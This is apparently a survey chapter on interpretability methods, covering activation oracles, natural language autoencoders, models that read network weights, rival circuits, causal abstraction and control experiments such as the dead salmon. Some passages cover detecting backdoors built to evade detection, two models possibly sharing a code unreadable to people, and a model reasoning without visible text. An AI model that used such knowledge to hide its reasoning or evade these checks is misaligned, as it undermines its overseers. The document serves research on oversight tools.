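Models trained to read activations answer questions about them directly, without running experiments. In an early example, *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, 2024) fed activations from Llama 3.1 8B into phi-2, a small model from a different family. It trained phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about properties of the text, such as its sentiment, and then tested whether phi-2 could tell when Llama was lying, which the training had not covered. After training on sentiment alone, phi-2 was right about 75% of the time. When the training also included questions about emotion and language, accuracy fell to about 50%, roughly chance. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

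Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used much more varied training data. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the subject model that researchers fine-tune to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation $v$ to the oracle's own residual stream $h$ at the matching placeholder:

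$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling gives the added activation the same length as $h$, so the oracle can take activations of very different sizes. The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds.

- *Questions about instructions.* The subject model has an instruction such as "act like a pirate", and the oracle has to answer questions about the assistant's character or tone.
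- *Yes-or-no questions.* These come from seven existing datasets and ask, for instance, whether a statement is true.
- *Context prediction.* The oracle receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens that came just before or after them. Any text can supply such examples.

Variety in the data helped fairly consistently here, unlike in the phi-2 experiments. Results were best with all three kinds of data in ten of the twelve combinations of subject model and test.

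The hardest test used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracle could not have recovered it from the text. But 21% is far too low to rely on a single answer, and an oracle is a language model that will answer fluently whether or not the activation contains the information. Even a correct answer shows only that the information is present, and testing whether the subject model uses it requires an intervention.

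### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn to report. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need such questions. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) resembles an SAE, except that it turns each activation into a written description instead of a sum of dictionary entries.

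An NLA has two parts, both language models with the subject model's architecture. The *verbaliser* receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. It has only the subject model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, plus a final learned step that converts its result into a reconstruction, $AR(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

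$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

The researchers report this as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\,\right]}$$

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Suppose the only two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), each squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. With reconstructions of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each squared error falls to 0.1 and the FVE rises to 0.8.

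Training was unstable when it began from plain copies of the subject model. The verbaliser had never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a token, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both parts a warm start. They cut off passages at random points, saved the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

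In the main phase, the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. Each description it writes earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. The reconstructor trains at the same time on the same descriptions. Each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE, which reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

This loss rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can turn into the right activation, whether or not they are true. The two parts could even develop a code that human readers can't understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and credit the warm start and a KL-divergence penalty with keeping the text readable. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries as short paragraphs with bold headings, and the finished NLAs still produce text in that format. Claude's summaries may therefore be part of why an NLA's descriptions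 seem plausible, and experiments with altered warm starts test how much they contribute.

The descriptions contain some false claims. For example, an NLA given a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. These *confabulations* usually fit the theme of the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

There is also some evidence from intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then scaled the difference between the two results and added it to the model's activation.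 The rhyme changed as intended in about half the attempts, most often to "mouse" or "house".

That is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, as described. It isn't evidence for the rest of the description, which also includes a "Foolish poetry!" heading that isn't in the prompt.

### Reading the weights themselves

Activations depend on the input, so a reader of activations may miss behaviour that the chosen inputs don't trigger. The weights, together with the architecture, determine what the network does on every input. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't simply train a *meta-model* to turn one network's weights into an interpretation. Much of the earlier work had more limited aims, such as recovering a network's training settings or its test performance.

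In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a meta-model to translate weights into programs. To get training networks whose programs they already knew, they generated about 533,000 short random programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and compiled each into weights with a tool called Tracr. On 1,000 new compiled networks, the meta-model wrote exactly the original program for 26% and a program that behaved the same way for 73%.

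Success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in an orderly pattern, while ordinary training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. The meta-model also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it read. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) did extract programs from small trained transformers, without using a trained meta-model. The method rewrote the whole network as a RASP program, then used interventions to find a small part that was enough to do the task. It often produced simple programs for networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in their training.

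In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with three billion parameters to read transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the language model had to compute the output of an MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that ignored the MLP's weights scored 45.1%, and the language model had learned the same shortcut. It reached 99% on unseen networks only after the researchers split the calculation into five passes and used ordinary code for the steps in between.

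They then trained a reader to answer questions about oddities in the weights, such as dead neurons, and tested it on networks with a *backdoor*, a hidden response to some trigger. It had seen no backdoors in training. The chance that it gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one was 0.93 for one common kind of backdoor and 0.81 across four kinds, including some designed to escape detection. Guessing would give 0.5. At the setting that caught 94% of the common kind, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues conclude that it detects statistical traces of a backdoor, not the mechanism itself.

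A month later, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, found that GPT-6 Astra could read weights without special training. They printed the weights of four small game-playing networks as text, and Astra named the game each one played. Astra also changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

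Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that these experiments used different methods. Astra worked from the printed weights alone in only three of them, on networks with at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. The game task was also easier than it sounds. Goedecke (2026) noted in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the prompt labelled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". With those labels, a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights shows where on the board each kind of object matters, which is enough to recognise most of the games. Willison (2026) repeated one of the game examples in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, using an open model small enough for a laptop.

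Two follow-up studies used Claude Opus 5.5 to find out how much of this is reading and how much is informed guessing. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, set the grading rules in advance and added controls. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It named three of four Atari games, with 14 of 20 attempts correct, and found the attention heads that copy characters in all 15 runs on small text models. But when asked which language those text models were trained on, it always answered "English", although one was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. Claude did better than Astra on one question, which of two versions of a language model was sycophantic (trained to flatter and agree). It was right in all six runs, while Astra had failed in all four of its attempts from weights alone.

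Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found similar guessing with image classifiers. Claude correctly identified one network's training data as CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes. Ahmed then renumbered the network's outputs, which moved the four vehicle classes to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude could still tell from the weights that these four belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it called the airplane class "bird". Even after Ahmed scrambled the weights and the network no longer worked, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10. Most of these results come from single runs, but they fit Kundu's. Claude can do accurate arithmetic on weights, but it fills in their meaning from its knowledge of familiar datasets.

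A successful repair also doesn't show that the model that made it understood the fault. Qwen tended to get stuck in loops while reasoning. Astra traced this to a direction that two MLP layers write to the residual stream, and removed that direction. In Kundu's replication, Claude changed only the output end of the network, which made word choice more random and altered the probabilities of the word "Wait" and of the end-of-reasoning marker. The score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. The two edits were quite different but worked about equally well, so neither improvement can establish where the fault lies.

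Access to the weights may matter less than the ability to calculate with them. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) had off-the-shelf language models audit clinical prediction networks, some with only 105 weights, and tested access to the weights separately from access to a calculator. As the title indicates, the calculator mattered more. Kabra and colleagues similarly found that accuracy rose only after ordinary code took over part of the calculation.

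### Covering many models

How well these methods keep up with new models depends on how much of the work people have to repeat for each one.

| Method | Training needed for a new subject model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| HyVE | None | A circuit and examples of the task |
| Mechanist | None | New experiments |
| Activation oracle | A new oracle for each base model, but none for its fine-tuned versions | Activations |
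| Natural language autoencoder | A new verbaliser and reconstructor | Activations from a large body of text |
| Weight oracle | None for new networks of the same tiny designs | Weights |
| Off-the-shelf model reading weights | None | Weights, and for larger networks Python |

Training an activation oracle takes fairly little compute: 10 hours on an H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Weight oracles are harder to scale, because feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

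The need for such tools is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only the model's text may therefore miss more of what it is doing. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to methods that inspect activations directly.

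Some researchers want to automate the whole process. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that experts in other fields could use without knowing how neural networks work. A doctor, for instance, could ask why a model gave some advice, get an explanation in medical terms and order a correction. The system would have to turn the doctor's question into a testable hypothesis about the model's internals.

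An Alignment Forum post, *prospects for alignment automation interpretability case*, proposes an automatic search for better interpretability methods. Each method would produce a general interpretation of a model and be scored on how much that interpretation improved speed and accuracy on a range of tasks. Testing on tasks held out from the search should favour methods that capture real structure in the model. Researchers could then improve interpretability by using more computing power. But the score would measure usefulness, and a useful interpretation can be partly false. This already happens on a smaller scale with NLAs, whose descriptions can help reconstruct an activation while getting the details wrong.

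## Theory: when the evidence fits more than one mechanism

Several explanations of a neural network can pass the same test, much as two different edits each repaired Qwen. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data are compatible with only one value. Similarly, a mechanism is identifiable if the evidence is compatible with only that mechanism. Separate networks trained on the same task may learn different algorithms, but a mechanism may not be identifiable even within a single, fixed network.

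### Two circuits that both pass

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has six components and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1.

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

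The output is the XOR of all six. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output always equals $x_2$.

Suppose one researcher proposes that the circuit is just $v_1$ (circuit A), and another proposes that it is $v_2$ and $v_4$ (circuit B). We test each proposal by setting every component outside the proposed circuit to 0 and comparing the result with the full network's.

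| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Full network | Circuit A: $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_4$ | Circuit B: $v_2 \oplus v_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both circuits match the network on every possible input, but they share no components and suggest different algorithms. Circuit A copies $x_2$, while circuit B computes whether the inputs differ and then uses $x_1$ to recover $x_2$.

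Two stricter tests also fail to distinguish circuits A and B. Removing either circuit from the full network leaves the output stuck at 0, so each looks necessary. Patching either circuit with its values from another input makes the network give that input's answer, so each seems to control the output. A finer intervention shows that neither circuit is the whole mechanism. Changing $v_2$ alone flips the output, although $v_2$ is not in circuit A, and changing $v_1$ alone flips it too, although $v_1$ is not in circuit B.

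In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with their activations. A neuron with three levels of activation, for example, can be read as two different gates, depending on where the line between "false" and "true" is drawn. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings.

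The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates.

These networks are tiny, and a function with only four possible inputs allows few tests of an explanation. A language task provides far more evidence, but a language model also has far more components that could form a rival explanation. Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do.

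### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Their search learns a set of edges that can do the task when every other edge is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both solved every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as random circuits of those sizes would. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model gave the right name about 46% of the time, which is close to chance. As in the toy network, each circuit looked both sufficient and necessary.

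The penalty was not essential. Twenty searches without it, each from a different random starting point, found circuits that averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

A counting argument helps explain this. Suppose a model has 20 edges, each of which adds between 0 and 1 to the logit difference. There are over a million ways to choose a subset of them, but every subset's total lies between 0 and 20. If that range is divided into 20,000 steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain the totals of more than 50 subsets. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the edges' contributions are roughly additive and the right answer wins by a clear margin, there are several faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof doesn't show that the model relies on each of them when it runs normally. With so many subsets to choose from, a search may assemble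 a working circuit from parts that do something else in the intact model.

The circuits were also less independent than their small overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues found 11 shared edges that reached over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of those alone reached 86.7%. When they excluded these three from the search, it no longer found an accurate circuit for the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the sentences into two sets, by which of the two names came first, and searched each set separately.

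That fits a different view, in which circuits that look different can be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D", and they varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, as if the models had specialised. But edges found only for one frequency range also helped on the others, and swapping internal activations between the ranges did no harm. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

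Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, then disabled components to confirm that the two rules used different parts of the network. The same tests detected differences both in the circuits' edges and in what the circuits computed. Different lists of edges are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms, unless each circuit fails on the other's inputs.

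*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for different variants of the same task can share few edges and work poorly on each other's examples. A single circuit for the whole task could therefore mix several mechanisms. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process in a similar way, then finding a circuit for each group.

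### Matching an algorithm to a network

The methods so far start with a circuit and then interpret it. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher first proposes an algorithm, then matches its variables to parts of the network's state and tests whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

A simple algorithm for the indirect-object task uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other person. In the base sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is named second, so the algorithm answers "Juana". If we replace the variable's value with the value from a source sentence whose giver is named first, the algorithm answers "Kristi". If the network uses this algorithm, copying the matching part of its state from the source into the base should make it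 answer "Kristi" too.

The matching part need not be a set of whole neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation $h$ in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates, $S$, stand for the variable. The swap takes those from the source, leaves the rest as they were in the base, and converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_S(h_{\text{source}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

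Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores the variable in their sum. The map turns each activation into a sum and a difference. If the base activation is (1, 0) and the source activation is (2, 3), the swap raises the sum from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference at 1, which gives (3, 2). The later layers then run on this new activation. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

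Méloux and colleagues also ran this test on their XOR network. They tried only two candidate algorithms, yet found 159 ways to match variables to neurons that scored a perfect 1, including some for each algorithm.

The map in the two-neuron example is linear, as most published maps are. This builds in the assumption that networks represent variables as directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it, and some features appear to be non-linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

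- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is important because, if every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input that produced it, and a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. For each pair of inputs, the map can send the swapped activation to one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. A perfect score may then reflect the map's complexity rather than the network's computation.

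Sutter and colleagues showed that this is also a problem in practice. They took Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and random weights, which could not do the indirect-object task. A non-linear map still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. With a linear map, the largest model's score rose during training roughly in step with its ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end.

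Such tests can still be useful despite the theorem, for two reasons. First, training may not find the perfect map that the theorem shows to exist. In a simpler task, the score for one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. Second, the score on the indirect-object task was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data. Testing on new names is therefore a simple way to detect a map that has memorised its examples, but it can't rule out a map that has learned the task in a general way and computes the answer in place of the network.

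### What a claim should specify

One response is to state claims more precisely. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should specify the *estimand*, which is the quantity that would answer their question; the *intervention class*, which is the set of manipulations the claim covers; and the *equivalence class*, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

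The claim that head 9.9 is a name mover could then be restated as "Restoring head 9.9's clean output moves the logit difference towards the right name, on average, across sentences of this form." The estimand is the average change, and the intervention is patching that head's whole output. The equivalence class includes every circuit that predicts the same change, whatever roles it gives to the backup heads. In the toy network, A and B are in the same equivalence class if only whole circuits are patched, but both are excluded from it if single components can be patched too.

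Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme to sort claims into associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests. The claim that its activations predict when it will refuse is about an association. The claim that changing them makes it refuse more often on a set of test prompts is about an intervention. The claim that it would have refused one particular prompt, had its activations been different, is a counterfactual. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the kinds later in the list. For example, a feature label that predicts where the feature is active shows only an association, and such labels can score well even on untrained networks.

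In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how readers interpret words like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it measures ambiguous wording more than false findings.

The hardest part of the proposal is listing every explanation in the equivalence class. Méloux and colleagues could list the rival explanations because their networks had only a handful of neurons. For a language model, researchers can list only the rivals they have thought of or searched for.

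### Circuits with formal guarantees

Another response is to prove that a circuit is faithful. Ordinary tests compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs, but the two may disagree on a slightly different input. Hadad and colleagues prove a bound for every input within a small distance of the samples. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verification program to prove that their logits never differ by more than a set amount. A related proof lets the activations outside the circuit take any value they could reach on a chosen range of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on which values are patched in.

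The proofs take a long time to compute. On small networks that classify photographs from CIFAR-10, an ordinary search took 0.23 seconds per circuit, but only 46.5% of its circuits held up across the whole range of nearby inputs. The search with proofs took an average of 2,971 seconds, about 13,000 times as long. All its circuits held up, and they were only slightly larger, with 19 components instead of 16. On TaxiNet, a set of images for steering aircraft on the ground, 9.5% of the circuits from the ordinary search held up. Current verification programs can't handle the largest models, so the method can't yet be used on the systems people most want to explain.

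Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" has several meanings. In the toy network, removing any one component from the circuit {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$} makes it unfaithful, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful. A search that removes one component at a time, as ACDC does with edges, can therefore stop at a circuit that still contains a smaller faithful one. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions under which that holds.

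None of this makes a circuit unique. Circuits A and B both match the toy network on every input, so both could be proved faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit would select A, but only because A is simpler.

### Prediction and control without uniqueness

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and change a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

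*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much researchers can control a model's answers without having a unique explanation of them. The interpretability company Goodfire had changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz tried something similar on three smaller models with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had on the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then favoured the intermediate answer, here "Simba". Using 12 random neurons instead never had this effect.

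Because there were only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. Across the 28 cases, the smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. Such pairs were most common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

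Any of these subsets is enough to make the model say "Simba". The alternatives matter a great deal when the goal is to ensure that a model can no longer do something dangerous, because disabling one route may leave another intact. The backup name movers show how this can happen in an ordinary model.

Control can also mislead people about what the neurons do. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried anything specific to the city in question. Someone who saw only the zeroing result could easily have concluded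 that they hold facts about capitals.

Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test supports wider predictions only if explanations that would fail elsewhere would also fail the test. The practical reply is therefore reasonable for uses that stay close to the tested inputs and interventions. Safety work often can't stay close to them, because the worrying cases may be ones that nobody has tested.

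### Why automated search makes this worse

Someone analysing a circuit by hand considers a few hypotheses, chosen partly for how well they fit what is already known about the network. A program may compare thousands of circuits and return the one that scores best. The more candidates it tries, the more likely one is to score well for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Research agents have a similar weakness. HyVE, for instance, doesn't check whether a rival hypothesis would have passed the same test.

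The results also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. EAP produced different circuits when only the names in the sentences changed.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter to someone relying on the conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and an auditor would expect two competent analysts to describe the same system compatibly. Mahale ran circuit searches for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and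 how large the circuit is. About half the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit, and two of those picked at random give different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributes the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributes it to late ones.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, a third of which had only ten edges. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers the statement named, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches found something real about the model, but not enough for two analysts to reliably agree.

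Mahale disputes that such circuits are versions of one mechanism, because their agreement in a test of function was barely above chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that two circuits are interchangeable without testing them on each other's inputs. The result doesn't refute Makou and colleagues, who compared circuits from a single method on a different task.

Automation also makes it easier to look for rival mechanisms. Researchers can run a search many times and keep only the edges that appear in most runs, as Makou and colleagues recommend, or penalise overlap to look for a different circuit, as Chen and colleagues did. Mahale proposes relying on a statement only if a large majority of reasonable settings produce it, which means at least 80% under the loosest version of the rule. But agreement alone is not enough, because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges in the same study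 all produced the same statement simply by touching every part of the model.

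## Control experiments: do scores fall when there is nothing to explain?

A high score supports an explanation only if the score would be lower with nothing to explain. Researchers check this with a *control experiment*, which runs the same procedure where there is nothing true to find. One example is the earlier test in which random circuits all produced the same statement about GPT-2 small. Other controls remove what the subject model has learned, withhold the explanation from the scorer, or have an explainer learn from false descriptions.

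### The dead salmon

The best-known control of this kind comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the brain where activity seemed to follow the task. A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes and tests each one, so if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, about 130 would pass. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports that a reanalysis that corrected for this found no active regions.

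In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They call a result a dead salmon when a full analysis still returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Their simplest example is BERT, an early Google language model, with all its weights set at random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs of whether each was positive. Some summaries of its activations correlated with positivity at the usual threshold for significance. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, also did better than guessing.

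Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations. It doesn't deal with the probe, whose success can be real. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still learn which patterns go with praise. The mistake is to compare the probe with guessing. Méloux and colleagues compare it instead with probes trained on many randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ randomised copies, the p-value is

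$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If none of the 20 copies matches the real network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. One match raises it to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

They applied the test to the trained BERT, using 100 randomised copies. Sentiment probes did much better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but much of it is already in the tokens.

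A real effect can still show up in this test. In Pythia-160M, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the model's embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. With randomised layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. The difference was clear by the final layers, so those layers had learned something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

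### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on SAE labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each model.

- *Trained.* The ordinary model.
- *Re-randomised.* The weights are random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One version also randomises the embeddings and another keeps them.
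- *Untrained.* The weights are those the model had before training began.
- *Noise inputs.* The model is trained, but each time a token occurs, a fresh random vector replaces its embedding. The word "papers" therefore looks different to the model every time.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features from each SAE and then scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for noise inputs were close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap. The gap was narrower in larger models, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use these scores on them.

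Labels for features in random networks can be correct. For example, one feature in an untrained model is active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about a tennis club, running shoes or medical simulators. A label that names the word will predict the feature's activations well, so its high score is justified. But the feature only shows which token the model received, which can be read from the input without an SAE.

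Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, most features responded to one token or a few, even in late layers. In the trained models, the spread grew with depth, and some features responded to many different words that a single label still covered. The average score did not reflect this difference.

A short calculation suggests why random networks have features to label at all. Suppose an input $x$ combines a few active properties out of many. If $z$ lists how strongly each property is present and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

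$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The properties in $z$ are the same as before, and only their directions have changed. For example, suppose the embedding of "papers" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "trainers" is (0, 1). The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) sends them to (2, 1) and (1, 3). Every occurrence of "papers" is now at (2, 1), so an SAE can still find a direction for it.

Real layers do more than multiply matrices, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random MLPs. The outputs were fairly easy to describe with a few features at a time, even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it, and the experiments don't show which effect matters more in a transformer.

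This is the best defence of the labelling methods, which may be describing real structure that does not come from training. The same point may explain why an earlier study of chess found that SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones. Words are rare and meaningful on their own, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, does not have to correspond to anything so simple in the input. Even if this defence is right, a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned.

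### SAEs that barely learn

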